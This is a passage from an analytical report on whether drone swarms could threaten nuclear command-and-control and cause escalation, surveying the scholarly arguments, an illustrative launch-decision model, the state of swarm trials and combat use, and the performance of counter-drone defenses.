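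Johnson gives more weight to what leaders believe than to what swarms can do, arguing that the mere perception that a disarming strike is feasible would be destabilizing. Horowitz and colleagues agree that a government may raise alert levels or delegate launch authority if it thinks automation threatens its deterrent, "whether that is correct or not". Acton makes the same point about hypersonic missiles in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, where he argues that Russia or China might use nuclear weapons first out of a mistaken fear that the United States was about to destroy them.

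Soviet alarm over the Pershing II gives some support to the argument from perception, since Soviet planners assumed the missile had a longer range than American officials admitted. But the argument is hard to refute, because leaders might believe swarms can decapitate a state even if they cannot. Only evidence of what leaders believe could settle the question, and these writers offer almost none about drones and command systems. Horowitz and colleagues quote two Russian strategists who wrote in 2009 that robotic systems might one day match the effect of nuclear weapons on the battlefield, but that is a fear of losing a conventional war. Leaders also have engineers and intelligence services to tell them what a swarm can do, although such services sometimes report what their superiors expect to hear, as happened in the VRYAN program.

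A command system may be easier to disable than the weapons it controls, which Press gives as a firmer reason for doubt. He counts roughly 500 targets that an attacker would have to hit to destroy American nuclear weapons on land and in port, including about 450 missile silos, but thinks the command system probably has only a few dozen critical points. The lower figure is compatible with the estimate of about 250 separate American systems, because many of those back one another up. Poorer nuclear states have fewer backups, and Press expects them to have more trouble hiding their mobile command posts.

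Press adds that a government may fear a disarming strike even if its communications have only slowed down, because the delay could give other weapons time to destroy its missiles.

A state's plans for its nuclear weapons also affect how much damage to its command system it can tolerate. A state that plans only to retaliate against a nuclear attack needs to send one simple order. Press writes that Russia, Pakistan and North Korea also rely on nuclear weapons to stop an enemy that is winning a conventional war. To use them that way, leaders must follow the battle for days or weeks, know which of their own weapons have survived, plan a limited strike and send the order. Then they must judge the strike's effect and still be able to negotiate. Even mild damage to the command system could make them doubt that they could do all this. Drones that could not stop Russian retaliation might still disrupt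 Russia's plans for limited nuclear use, so an attack well short of decapitation could frighten a government.

### How protective measures alarm a rival

Horowitz and colleagues expect the least secure nuclear states to take the greatest risks with automation. A government confident that it can retaliate has little to gain from automating more of its nuclear forces, but one that expects to lose its command system may automate its warning sensors to respond faster, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms that can stay out for long periods, or let machines handle more of the launch process. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes similar reasoning in the case for automated retaliation, which very few scholars support. The main historical example is Perimeter, a single case that cannot establish a general pattern.

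A state can send its mobile missiles out of their bases so that an attacker cannot find them all. But if only the top leaders can order a launch, the attacker can prevent one by killing them. Press concludes that dispersal works only if someone lower in the chain of command can also fire the missiles, which raises the danger of an unauthorized launch.

Missiles leaving their bases and emergency wartime radio networks coming on the air are also what a rival would expect to see before a nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues note that a state preparing to launch under attack might look much like one preparing to strike first. Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) connects this to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. The result can be inadvertent escalation, in which a state does something it considers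 harmless and unknowingly crosses a line that matters to its rival. Accidental escalation, by contrast, results from a malfunction, a human error or a loss of control over forces.

However, a rival can react only to what it sees. Eisenhower kept his predelegation instructions secret, and the Soviet Union did the same with Perimeter. Secret measures may cause an accident or an unauthorized launch, but they do not give a rival a reason to strike first. Slow, visible improvements, such as a spare command post, are less alarming than a sudden dispersal of missiles during a crisis.

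Even then, leaders rarely strike first. The United States put its nuclear forces on higher alert in 1962 and 1973, and the Soviet Union did not attack. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and they cite an article by the political scientist Dan Reiter whose title includes the claim that preemptive wars "almost never happen". The rival's response is therefore the most doubtful step in the argument. But the record is only modestly reassuring, because ten crises that each carried a 5 percent risk of nuclear war would still have about a 60 percent chance of all passing peacefully.

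### Conventional attacks that look like a nuclear opening

Acton's work on entanglement describes a more plausible route to nuclear use, because it can start from an ordinary conventional war. Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one uses the same radar to track conventional missiles and to warn of nuclear ones. Its enemy destroys the radar so that conventional missiles can get through. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls this an "incidental attack" because the damage to the nuclear command system is a side effect. The victim now has a gap in its nuclear warning and cannot be sure why the enemy made it, since an enemy preparing a nuclear strike might well have started with the same radar.

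In his 2018 article, Acton describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. One is crisis instability, in which the victim fears losing its nuclear weapons and fires them first. Another is "misinterpreted warning", in which the victim mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. It might then escalate even if confident that its own weapons would survive.

Acton calls the third the "damage-limitation window". The United States has contingency plans to destroy some of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched, and such an operation would depend on US sensors and communications. If American leaders thought they were about to lose these, they might act while they still could. Acton thinks such an operation would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, but he worries that political leaders might not understand this, or might be reluctant to give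 up the option in a large war.

He thinks the danger is growing for several reasons besides better conventional weapons. The United States has saved money by relying more on shared systems and keeping fewer backups. Chinese, Russian and American plans for conventional war all include attacks on the enemy's command systems. These dangers can arise even if nobody wants ambiguity. A study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that Russia keeps nuclear and conventional forces together for economic and administrative reasons, not to deter attacks on the conventional ones.

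The way the United States fights adds to the problem. Press notes that almost every major US operation since 1991 has begun with air and missile strikes on radars, military communications and leaders. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, killing leaders who also help make nuclear decisions could amount to decapitation, whatever the attacker intended. Acton expects that NATO, with few troops near the Baltic states, would probably strike command systems deep inside Russia to buy time for reinforcements. Stationing more troops there would make those strikes less necessary but would provoke Russia in peacetime.

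A measure against decapitation can make an incidental attack more dangerous. Acton reports that China seems to be considering launch under attack, probably as a temporary posture in a crisis. This posture would make China depend much more on its warning sensors. If the United States then struck sensors that China also used for conventional defense, China's leaders could conclude that they had to use their nuclear weapons or lose them.

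Swarms could make such attacks more common and more ambiguous. Losing several shared systems at once to a swarm would look more like part of a plan than losing a single radar would. Horowitz and colleagues add that autonomous weapons might hit part of a regional command network linked to nuclear forces without any commander intending it. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagines an AI system on a US warship mistaking a Chinese reconnaissance swarm for an attack and firing first, after which Chinese systems recommend a limited nuclear demonstration. The scenario, which Johnson presents as fiction, illustrates how a misreading could spread but is not evidence of how likely one is.

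### Launching or waiting: an illustrative model

A simple model can show how doubts about the command system might affect a decision to launch. Its numbers are invented. A government receives a warning of a decapitation strike, and its leaders can launch nuclear weapons now or wait. The decision depends on four quantities:

- *q* is the probability that the warning is a real decapitation attempt.
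- *s* is the chance that command survives if leaders wait.
- *L* is the loss from failing to retaliate.
- *F* is the loss from launching by mistake.

Leaders who wait suffer a loss only if the attempt is real and command does not survive, so their expected loss is *q*(1 − *s*)*L*. Leaders who launch suffer a loss only if the warning is false, so theirs is (1 − *q*)*F*. Launching early is preferable when waiting has the larger expected loss, which means when

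*q* / (1 − *q*) > *F* / ((1 − *s*)*L*)

The left side is the odds that the warning is real. Suppose that a mistaken launch would be ten times as bad as a failure to retaliate. Leaders who think their command system has a 95 percent chance of surviving should then launch only if the odds are better than 200 to 1, a probability of about 0.995. If fear of swarms lowers their estimate of survival to 60 percent, odds of 25 to 1 are enough, a probability of about 0.96. The chance of a mistaken launch that these leaders would accept therefore rises from about 0.5 percent to almost 4 percent.

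The table gives the probability that leaders would need for other values.

| Chance that command survives | *F* = *L* | *F* = 10*L* | *F* = 100*L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.952 | 0.995 | 0.9995 |
| 60 percent | 0.714 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| 0 percent | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.990 |

How leaders weigh a mistaken launch against a failure to retaliate matters at least as much as how vulnerable their command system is. If they consider a mistaken launch ten times as bad, they should wait unless they are at least 91 percent sure of an attack, even when they expect to lose all command. Leaders who consider the two equally bad might launch when they are barely more than 50 percent sure.

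The probability that a warning is real also depends on the political situation. Suppose a warning is 1,000 times as likely to appear during a real attempt as at other times. In peacetime, leaders might put the odds of an attempt at 1 to 100,000 before the warning and 1 to 100 after it, which is far too low to launch. In a crisis, they might put the odds at 1 to 20 before the warning and 50 to 1 after it. With *F* = 10*L*, that is high enough to launch if they think command has a 60 percent chance of surviving, but not if they think it has a 95 percent chance. In this example, leaders launch only if they are in a crisis and their command system is vulnerable.

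Swarms have opposing effects in the model. They may lower the chance that command survives. But if drones are common and hard to identify, a report of drones near a command post is weak evidence of a decapitation attempt, and careful leaders would be slower to launch. Frightened leaders may be less careful. Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst and spend less effort finding out who was responsible.

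The model leaves out a great deal. Besides launching or waiting, leaders can move to a safer place or call the rival government, and waiting may bring better information. They can only guess at the chance that command will survive. The model also omits the rival's reactions, though one side's preparations would raise the other's estimate that an attack was coming. Because retaliation cannot undo the damage from an attack, some leaders might see little loss in failing to retaliate once deterrence has failed.

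For drones, the model's most important omission is the harm that launching does even when the attempt is real. If the attempt is purely conventional, launching turns it into a nuclear war. If the harm from doing that is *K*, launching can be worthwhile only if (1 − *s*)*L* is greater than *K*, however certain the warning is. Leaders who consider a mistaken nuclear war ten times as bad as a failure to retaliate would presumably consider a nuclear war started this way nearly as bad as a mistaken one, so they should never launch in response to a conventional attack alone.

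Fear of swarms is therefore most likely to cause an early launch in two situations. In the first, leaders believe the drones are preparing the way for nuclear missiles, which makes Acton's work on ambiguity especially relevant. In the second, they expect to lose their regime and their lives anyway and no longer care much about the additional harm a nuclear war would do.

### Objections to the argument

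The most obvious objection is that drones are too slow to force a hasty launch. Johnson answers that swarms could suppress defenses for faster weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, but then it is the missiles that shorten the time for a decision. A better answer is that drones launched from nearby could arrive without warning. That threat, however, gives leaders a stronger reason to adopt predelegation or a fail-deadly system than to adopt launch on warning, which depends on detecting the attack in time.

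Other critics reply that submarines would survive. Horowitz and colleagues explain why drones would struggle to hunt them. An attacker has to detect a submarine, identify it and track it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors, limited batteries and poor communications. The attacker would also need to find every submarine at nearly the same time. Only British and Chinese submarines have to pass through narrow waters to reach their main targets, and China also has land-based missiles that can reach the whole United States. Johnson accepts that experts strongly dispute whether drones could make submarines vulnerable.

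Submarines are a good answer to the fear of losing every weapon, but only a partial answer to the fear of decapitation, because a submarine that never receives an order may not fire. Surviving submarines preserve the ability to retaliate only if orders can still reach them or their crews can act without new ones, as British crews can under the letters of last resort. States without submarines on constant patrol cannot rely on this protection.

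Leaders may also fear a mistaken nuclear war much more than a failure to retaliate. The table shows how strongly that would favor waiting, and Petrov's conduct in 1983 is consistent with it. But Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on Lora Saalman's research on Chinese views, write that American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack. They explain that a false alarm is the greater danger for a state that knows it can retaliate, while a state that is less sure has more to lose from a missed attack. However, Arceneaux places China among the states that keep the tightest control over their weapons, so fear of a missed attack evidently does not always lead a government to loosen its control.

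Swarms might also make command systems safer. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that uncrewed aircraft could stay in the air for long periods and relay messages if satellites failed, and that automated networks could repair themselves after an attack. Better analysis of sensor data could reassure leaders that no attack was coming. Johnson adds that swarms could form a wall against incoming missiles or act as decoys. Cimbala thinks drones could provide continuous surveillance and help a state keep the means to retaliate.

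Horowitz and colleagues admit that many of these benefits are speculative, and they do not know whether automation will make nuclear war more or less likely overall. Rivals would also find some of the benefits more threatening than others. A wall of drones that could stop missiles might worry a weaker state, because it could also stop that state's retaliation after a first strike. Spare communication relays are much less threatening because they do little to weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. They also give leaders a reason to wait, since they make command more likely to survive.

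## Trials and fielded systems: how far swarming has come

By the end of 2026, one person could direct a hundred or more drones in a test, and small groups of Ukrainian drones could autonomously coordinate which of them would attack and when. Specialists disagree about whether any of this is swarming.

Bates and Quick (2025) interviewed at least a hundred specialists for *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* and reported "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere." They do not count Chinese drone light shows, teams that follow a leader drone, or a hundred drones under one operator as swarming. RUSI calls the current technology "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation. It says that live-fire trials have demonstrated swarms to some extent, but that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. In *NATO Drones*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Fink and Westlake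 (2026) maintain that Ukraine already uses swarm systems in combat.

Bates and Fink both have a commercial interest in the answer. Bates runs a startup that licenses the kind of software she thinks a real swarm needs, and Fink is the US chief executive of Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company that sells swarm software to Ukraine's forces.

### A scale of coordination

Much of the disagreement disappears once the different kinds of group have separate names.

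| Kind of group | What the drones do for themselves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Massed drones | Each follows its own route or its own pilot | Russian long-range drone attacks on Ukraine |
| One operator, many drones | Each steers and avoids collisions, but a person or central computer assigns the tasks | The technology RUSI describes |
| Task-sharing group | A person chooses the area or target, and the drones settle who attacks and when | Swarmer's software in Ukraine |
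| Leaderless swarm | The group keeps a shared picture of events and reassigns tasks when it loses members or the situation changes | No confirmed use in combat |

Bates and Quick use "swarm" only for leaderless drone groups, whereas Fink and Westlake also use it for groups that share tasks but have a human operator who confirms the target. Kallenborn's definition probably includes both, since the drones in each respond to one another.

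Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's global chief executive, defines a swarm almost as strictly as Bates and Quick do. According to *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), he told interviewers that every member of a swarm must know everything about the others and be able to decide without a leader. He acknowledged that this kind of cooperation is not yet widespread.

It is still unclear how often Ukrainian drones divide tasks among themselves. Fink and Westlake write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. But in late 2025 The Cipher Brief, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that units had used it for swarms just over 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. Some of the difference may reflect growth since then, but most of the 100,000 missions probably used the software for something simpler, such as helping one pilot manage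 several drones.

Ukrainian officials are also more cautious than the company. In Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality* (2026), the head of Ukraine's defense AI center says swarms are "in the testing phase", and the deputy commander-in-chief says existing projects are growing but "not large-scale". Task-sharing groups are therefore in use, but only to a limited extent.

### Trials in the air

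The number of drones that one person can control has grown quickly. A 2007 study cited by RUSI predicted that nobody would reliably control more than five vehicles, even perfectly autonomous ones. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, and a year later the US military released about 100 small Perdix drones from a fighter aircraft. By 2020 it had dropped about 1,000 miniature CICADA drones from a transport plane, according to Geopolitical Monitor. CICADAs are unpowered gliders, so that test demonstrated how to deliver drones in large numbers more than how to coordinate them.

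Hungarian researchers have reported a design for 100 drones that fly without a central controller, using rules modelled on animal flocks. This is some evidence against the claim that no one has achieved true swarming. But flocking drones only have to coordinate their movement, while an attacking swarm would also have to coordinate what to hit and what to do after losses.

China has publicized the largest recent military tests. In January 2026, state television showed a National University of Defense Technology experiment in which one soldier controlled a large swarm, according to Asia Society (2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that the swarm had more than 200 fixed-wing drones, which could negotiate with one another to switch between reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles. If the drones worked as described, they came close to a leaderless swarm. One of the university's researchers said that the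 drones had flown in electromagnetic interference and could plan their own routes when jammed. However, the testers chose the interference, and an enemy would choose it to exploit the drones' weaknesses.

A second Chinese system, Atlas, lets one person control 96 drones. In a demonstration that aired in March 2026, reconnaissance drones picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets and passed on its position, according to We Are The Mighty. The targets had no reported defenses. The state-owned manufacturer's engineers said the drones can finish the mission together "even with zero signal". Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) finds this somewhat credible because Chinese civilian developers have made similar claims. The engineers may mean only that the drones can keep working without contact with their operator. If the drones also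 lost contact with one another, they could continue with a shared plan but would have difficulty coordinating a new one.

China is also working on ways to bring drones within range. The Jiu Tian, an uncrewed aircraft it unveiled in November 2024, can reportedly carry up to 100 smaller drones more than 4,000 miles. A carrier like this would overcome small drones' short range, but the 11-ton Jiu Tian is much easier to detect than the drones it carries.

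### Small groups in combat

Ukraine provides the best evidence of coordination against a real enemy, though the groups are much smaller. In a typical Swarmer mission, one drone maps a route to a Russian position and two armed drones follow. After an operator marks the area, the drones decide which of the two will strike and when, according to The Decoder. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions overloaded the communications network. Adding drones can crowd a network quickly because, if each pair exchanges messages directly, 3 drones need 3 links, 8 need 28, and 100 need 4,950. Designers can reduce the load by having drones exchange messages only with their neighbors, but news of a loss then takes longer to reach the whole group.

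Kupriienko says a swarm can now include up to 690 drones. Kryzhanivska reports that Kupriienko's company had spent the previous six or seven months preparing groups of ten or more small attack drones for operational use. The 690 figure is probably what the software can handle in principle.

Coordination is also different from full autonomy, in which drones choose and attack targets without human approval. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a report that Ukraine tested ten drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without human input. If confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. But it would count as swarming only if the drones also exchanged information and adjusted to one another.

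Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Another CSIS report, which The Decoder summarized in April 2026, found that humans still made all attack decisions on the battlefield and that true swarms were a distant goal. It put the hit rate of small attack drones at 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation, compared with 10 to 20 percent without it. Such improvements in individual drones can help an attacker a great deal even if the drones never coordinate. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads a Ukrainian drone autonomy company, told the Lviv conference covered by Kyiv Post that swarms are "totally overhyped".

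### At sea and under water

Public trials of coordinated boats have been smaller than those of aircraft. In 2016 the US Navy tested four uncrewed boats that patrolled an area of the Chesapeake Bay together. When an unknown vessel entered, the boats decided which of them would approach it. The intruder was another boat in the exercise and did not shoot or jam. In 2018 a Chinese company sailed 56 small boats in formation, which tested steering and spacing without an opponent.

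RUSI reports that Ukraine has launched small aerial drones from uncrewed boats in combat and destroyed costly air defenses. This combines platforms from two domains, but it does not require the boats and drones to coordinate autonomously. According to *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), from the US defense research organization CNA, China could launch swarms against ships from land, sea or air. The Chinese navy is also training to defend against drone attacks. At the start of its 2026 training year, one unit practiced against several waves of low-flying attack drones.

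Radio waves travel only a short distance through seawater, and sound carries much less data, so underwater vehicles have trouble keeping one another informed. In 2021 Harvard researchers avoided this problem with a small group of fish-like robots that used cameras to watch one another's blue lights. In a clear, still laboratory tank, the robots gathered, dispersed and circled without a leader or a radio link. Cameras would be of little use over the distances at which a navy searches for submarines. No public trial has come close to showing a large underwater swarm tracking a submarine that is trying to escape.

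### In orbit

Several states have practiced flying satellites close to one another. In March 2025, General Michael Guetlein, then the second-highest officer of the US Space Force, said commercial trackers had observed five objects maneuvering around each other "in synchronicity and in control", which he called "dogfighting in space". The Space Force identified them as Chinese satellites that had carried out a series of close approaches in low Earth orbit in 2024.

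Observers on the ground can measure a satellite's path but cannot easily tell whether controllers or the satellite itself planned it. Orbits are predictable, so Chinese controllers could have calculated each maneuver in advance, which would make the five satellites closer to a piloted formation than to a swarm. The maneuvers are still evidence that China can bring several satellites near a chosen object at a chosen time, the ability an attacker would need most.

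Other close approaches have involved fewer satellites. In early 2020 American officials complained that two Russian satellites were following a US spy satellite. In January 2022 a Chinese satellite, Shijian-21, docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of geosynchronous orbit, the high orbit that many communications and early-warning satellites use. The dead satellite could not move away, though a working one might. The United States has also flown inspection satellites near geosynchronous orbit since 2014.

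The clearest example of satellites sharing decisions is a civilian science mission that faced no deliberate jamming. NASA's four small Starling satellites, launched in 2023, exchanged data directly and divided up observations of the upper atmosphere without instructions from the ground.

### The case for swarms in offensive operations

In *The Art of Swarming*, an October 2026 CSIS report, the political scientist Benjamin Jensen argues that drone swarms could change how wars are fought even though the technology is immature. Cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly for armies to gather their forces for an attack. Jensen thinks swarms could make offensives practical again if commanders have a clear concept of how to use them. He explores how US forces might use swarms in Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics.

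The condition about a clear concept means that buying drones in large numbers would not be enough. In *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative* (2023), Jensen called himself a "shameless swarming enthusiast" and described a decade of work that included wargames modelled on Mongol horse archers and ways to exploit the price gap between drones and interceptors.

His scenarios are proposals for future operations, not evidence that swarms can already carry them out. They still matter to the fear of decapitation because Kaliningrad is a Russian territory with an early-warning radar and nuclear-capable missiles. An American swarm offensive there would risk the kind of incidental attack that worries Acton.

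### How well defenses have worked

*Countering the Swarm* has some of the most detailed public figures on defense against drones. Between October 2023 and February 2024, one US Army brigade shot down 93 of the roughly 115 drones (about 80 percent) that Iranian-backed militias fired at eight bases in the Middle East. Most attacks involved one or two drones. The largest involved five, but they arrived 15 minutes apart, so the defenders could deal with them one by one.

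Most of the radars that soldiers used could detect a drone only about four miles away, and the soldiers had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect it, identify it and fire, all by hand. Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell expect this process to fail against larger attacks, especially by drones that cooperate. It also failed against a single drone in January 2024, when the crew at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan, dismissed the drone's radar signal as "possibly birds or trash" and it killed three American soldiers.

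In the Red Sea, US ships and aircraft shot down an estimated 480 drones launched by Yemen's Houthi forces between November 2023 and January 2025. About 18 percent of Houthi attacks on shipping, including missile attacks, caused damage, mostly to commercial ships. None directly damaged an American warship. The Navy used more than a billion dollars' worth of interceptors, which left its stocks dangerously low.

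Israel and its partners did even better against a larger attack in April 2024. Iran launched about 170 drones together with missiles, and the Israeli military said none of the drones entered Israeli territory. But these drones had to fly for hours over countries where aircraft could intercept them, so the defenders had far more warning than they would against drones launched near their targets, as in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web.

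Russia's attacks on Ukraine are the main test of defenses against massed drones. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* counts 157 large coordinated attacks with drones and missiles since September 2022. Their average size grew from about 100 weapons to nearly 300 by 2025. The Marine Corps Association's *Exquisite and Insufficient* reports that Ukraine routinely shot down 80 to 100 percent of Shahed drones when attacks were small, and that the drones became more effective as attacks grew. RUSI, by contrast, cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones, because Russia lacks good software for planning them.

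Both could be right if they are measuring different things. Suppose a defender shoots down 80 percent of 20 drones and later 90 percent of 300. Four drones get through in the first attack and 30 in the second, even though each drone in the second was half as likely to succeed. Russia also improved its drones and tactics as it built more drones, so comparing the figures over time does not isolate the effect of numbers. The figures also do not measure the effect of swarming, because the drones did not coordinate with one another.

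High-power microwave weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy, may be the best defense against a true swarm because they can hit many drones at once. In an August 2025 test in Indiana, a system called Leonidas brought down 49 small drones simultaneously. Pettyjohn told The Cipher Brief that such weapons need a lot of energy and have a very short range, so a defender also needs guns, interceptors and jammers farther out. Microwave weapons must also avoid damaging the defender's own electronics, which is a serious constraint next to a radar or a communications center.

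A defense that does well in tests may still fail in combat. The prototypes that the US brigade tried in the Middle East had easily beaten imitation enemy drones in the United States, but every one of them failed against Iranian-made drones. The soldiers made all their successful interceptions with established weapons.

### From a demonstration to a defended command system

Swarms could disappoint their users in the same way. The Chinese demonstrations and most American trials took place in areas the testers controlled, and the public usually saw only the successful runs. Samuel Bendett, an analyst who advises CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the main difficulty for a swarm is adapting when the battlefield changes. He thinks a fixed site such as an airfield would be easier to attack than a moving force. By that reasoning, a radar or an antenna is an easier target than a mobile leader or an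 airborne command post. According to the Hoover Institution, swarms cannot destroy hardened or deeply buried targets, so a bunker is harder still.

A swarm also depends on accurate information about its targets. Fink and Westlake, who favor the technology, warn that autonomy "does not compensate for unreliable information" and can speed up the consequences of a mistake. In the Atlas demonstration, the command vehicle was certain to be one of three targets in a small area, but an attacker looking for a president and several successors would not have that certainty.

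The trials also did not test coordination over long distances. Each group flew or sailed within a single area, where its members could communicate over short links, but the parts of a national command system may be hundreds or thousands of kilometers apart. An attacker would need a separate group for each site and would have to either set the timing beforehand or rely on long-distance communications that the defender could jam. Each group might adapt to events around it, but the attack as a whole would still depend on a human plan.

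A single successful test also provides little evidence of reliability. A planner who wanted to be 95 percent confident that a swarm would succeed at least 90 percent of the time would need 29 successful tests in a row, because a system with a 90 percent success rate has only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 29. The tests would also have to resemble the real attack, with defenders trying to win. No state has publicly reported such a series, though a military that had practiced against a copy of an enemy's command post would have strong reason to keep the results secret.

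## Technical analysis: what swarms could do to command systems from air, sea and space

Drones could probably damage the exposed parts of a nuclear command system, such as radars, antennas and parked aircraft. They could do much less damage to a deep bunker, a moving command post or a submarine on patrol. In orbit, small satellites could threaten a few large ones, but a constellation of thousands would be very hard to disable. These conclusions are partly inferred, because most published technical work covers either nuclear missile attacks on command systems or uncrewed vehicles that hunt submarines, and little covers swarms and nuclear command systems together.

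### The standard set by missiles

Nuclear missiles have threatened command systems for more than 60 years, so the question is what drones would add. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) gives a timeline for the American response to a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites would detect the launch after about one minute, staff would reach the president between four and nine minutes after launch, and radars would confirm the attack at about ten minutes. The president would then have roughly 20 minutes to move to safety, decide on a response and send the order.

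A fractional orbital bombardment system would leave less time. It puts a nuclear warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it completes one orbit. Wright and Fetter calculate that such a warhead could travel from Russia to the United States in under 20 minutes, which would halve the president's time. They still expect the United States could respond. They are more concerned about a version disguised as a satellite launch, because the first sign of attack would be the engine burn that starts the descent, a few minutes before the explosion. Even then, they think a state would take the risk only if it already believed an American nuclear strike was likely.

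They treat ten minutes' warning as a rough threshold, below which a president might be unable to relocate or order retaliation. A propeller drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour covers 30 kilometers in ten minutes, so it could leave less warning than that only if defenders failed to notice it until it was within 30 kilometers. This is quite possible, since most of the radars that US soldiers used in the Middle East detected drones only about four miles (six kilometers) away.

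But the threshold is too strict for drones that carry conventional explosives. A president has to get far away or deep underground to survive a nuclear explosion, while a strong shelter in the same building may be enough to survive a small conventional warhead.

### Air: exposed equipment and protected commanders

Radars and antennas have to stand in the open to work, and command aircraft are exposed whenever they are on the ground. Small warheads can damage such equipment if they land close enough. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, explain that a weapon ten times as accurate can destroy the same hardened target with a thousandth of the explosive yield. By that rule, a 50-kilogram charge has to land about 180 times closer than a 300-kiloton nuclear warhead to have the same effect. If the nuclear warhead could destroy a structure from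 three kilometers away, a drone carrying the 50-kilogram charge would have to come within about 16 meters, which a well-guided drone can do.

Accuracy does not help much against a command post under a mountain. Fetter and Sankaran expect that destroying one would still take a high-yield nuclear warhead. Hays (2026), a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, warns in *On the Precipice* that modern earth-penetrating weapons create new problems for even the hardest American bunkers, but these weapons are far too heavy for small drones. Drones might still isolate the people inside a bunker for a time, without hurting them, by cutting its links to the outside.

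Fixed sites are also vulnerable because an enemy knows where they are. Edelman expects that a nuclear decapitation attack would destroy the well-known alternates to the Pentagon's command center, and therefore considers mobile and airborne command posts critical. Unlike a bunker, a mobile command post may have thin walls, but drones would still have trouble destroying it because an attacker has to find it, recognize it and follow it until a weapon arrives.

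Fetter and Sankaran describe how difficult each step is. Optical satellites can see the ground only in daylight and without heavy cloud, conditions that hold over land about 30 percent of the time. Radar satellites work at night and through clouds, and hundreds or thousands of small ones could watch the Earth's surface persistently. But an attacker must still pick out the right vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile launcher that looked like one of the hundreds of thousands of ordinary semi-trucks on Soviet roads. A state can disguise a command post in the same way and cheaply set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

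Drones might help most with the last step. A ballistic missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new target information in flight, because an enemy might interfere with the signal. An attacker would need several nuclear warheads, and perhaps dozens, to cover everywhere one vehicle could have gone in the meantime. A drone already circling overhead could follow the vehicle. But it would have to survive over enemy territory, where air defenses can shoot at it and its mere presence in peacetime would be a serious incident.

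Range is the other constraint. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) points out that most current swarms consist of small drones that cannot fly far. Larger drones could carry heavier warheads farther, but Kallenborn expects more capable swarms to cost more, which would offset part of their advantage. An attacker either brings cheap drones close to their targets in advance and risks discovery, or pays for fewer, larger drones that are easier to detect.

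Kallenborn thinks swarms could be effective for assassination because they can overwhelm a leader's defenses. But he also notes that they lack stealth, and expects them to appeal mainly to attackers who do not mind being identified. This conflicts with the argument that swarms would let a state attack anonymously. Both views could be right if drones are easy to notice when they arrive but hard to trace to their owner.

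### How many drones get through

A simple calculation shows why numbers worry defenders. Suppose the defense stops each drone with probability *p*, independently of the others. It stops all *n* drones with probability *p*ⁿ, so at least one gets through with probability

1 − *p*ⁿ

If 100 drones attack and the defense has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, there is a 99.4 percent chance that at least one gets through, and on average five do. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 100, the defense would need about a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one.

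However, a drone that gets through may hit a decoy, miss the vital part, fail to explode or cause damage that engineers can repair within hours. If each drone that gets through has a 20 percent chance of disabling the target, the attack succeeds about 63 percent of the time instead of 99 percent. A sturdier target may need many hits. If it needs ten, enough of the same 100 drones would get through only about 3 percent of the time.

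The calculation also assumes that whether one drone gets through is independent of what happens to the others, which is rarely true. Sometimes the dependence favors the attacker. For example, a defender with 60 interceptors and no other weapons can stop at most 60 drones, so at least 40 of the 100 get through however good the interceptors are.

In other cases it favors the defender, because drones of the same type share weaknesses. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a survey of drone security, describes how an adversary could inject false commands into the links between drones or exploit a swarm's control algorithm to make its drones collide. If the defender had a 30 percent chance of finding such a weakness and stopping the whole swarm, the attacker's chance of getting at least one drone through would fall from 99 to about 70 percent, and sending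 more drones of the same type could not raise it above 70.

Kallenborn points out that massed drones are less vulnerable to this because they have no links to one another for a defender to disrupt. Coordination lets a swarm adapt when it loses members, but it can also cause the whole swarm to fail at once in a way that separately programmed drones would not. An attacker who knows the location of a fixed radar may gain little from coordination and might prefer the simpler option of massed drones.

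### Sea: finding submarines and cutting them off

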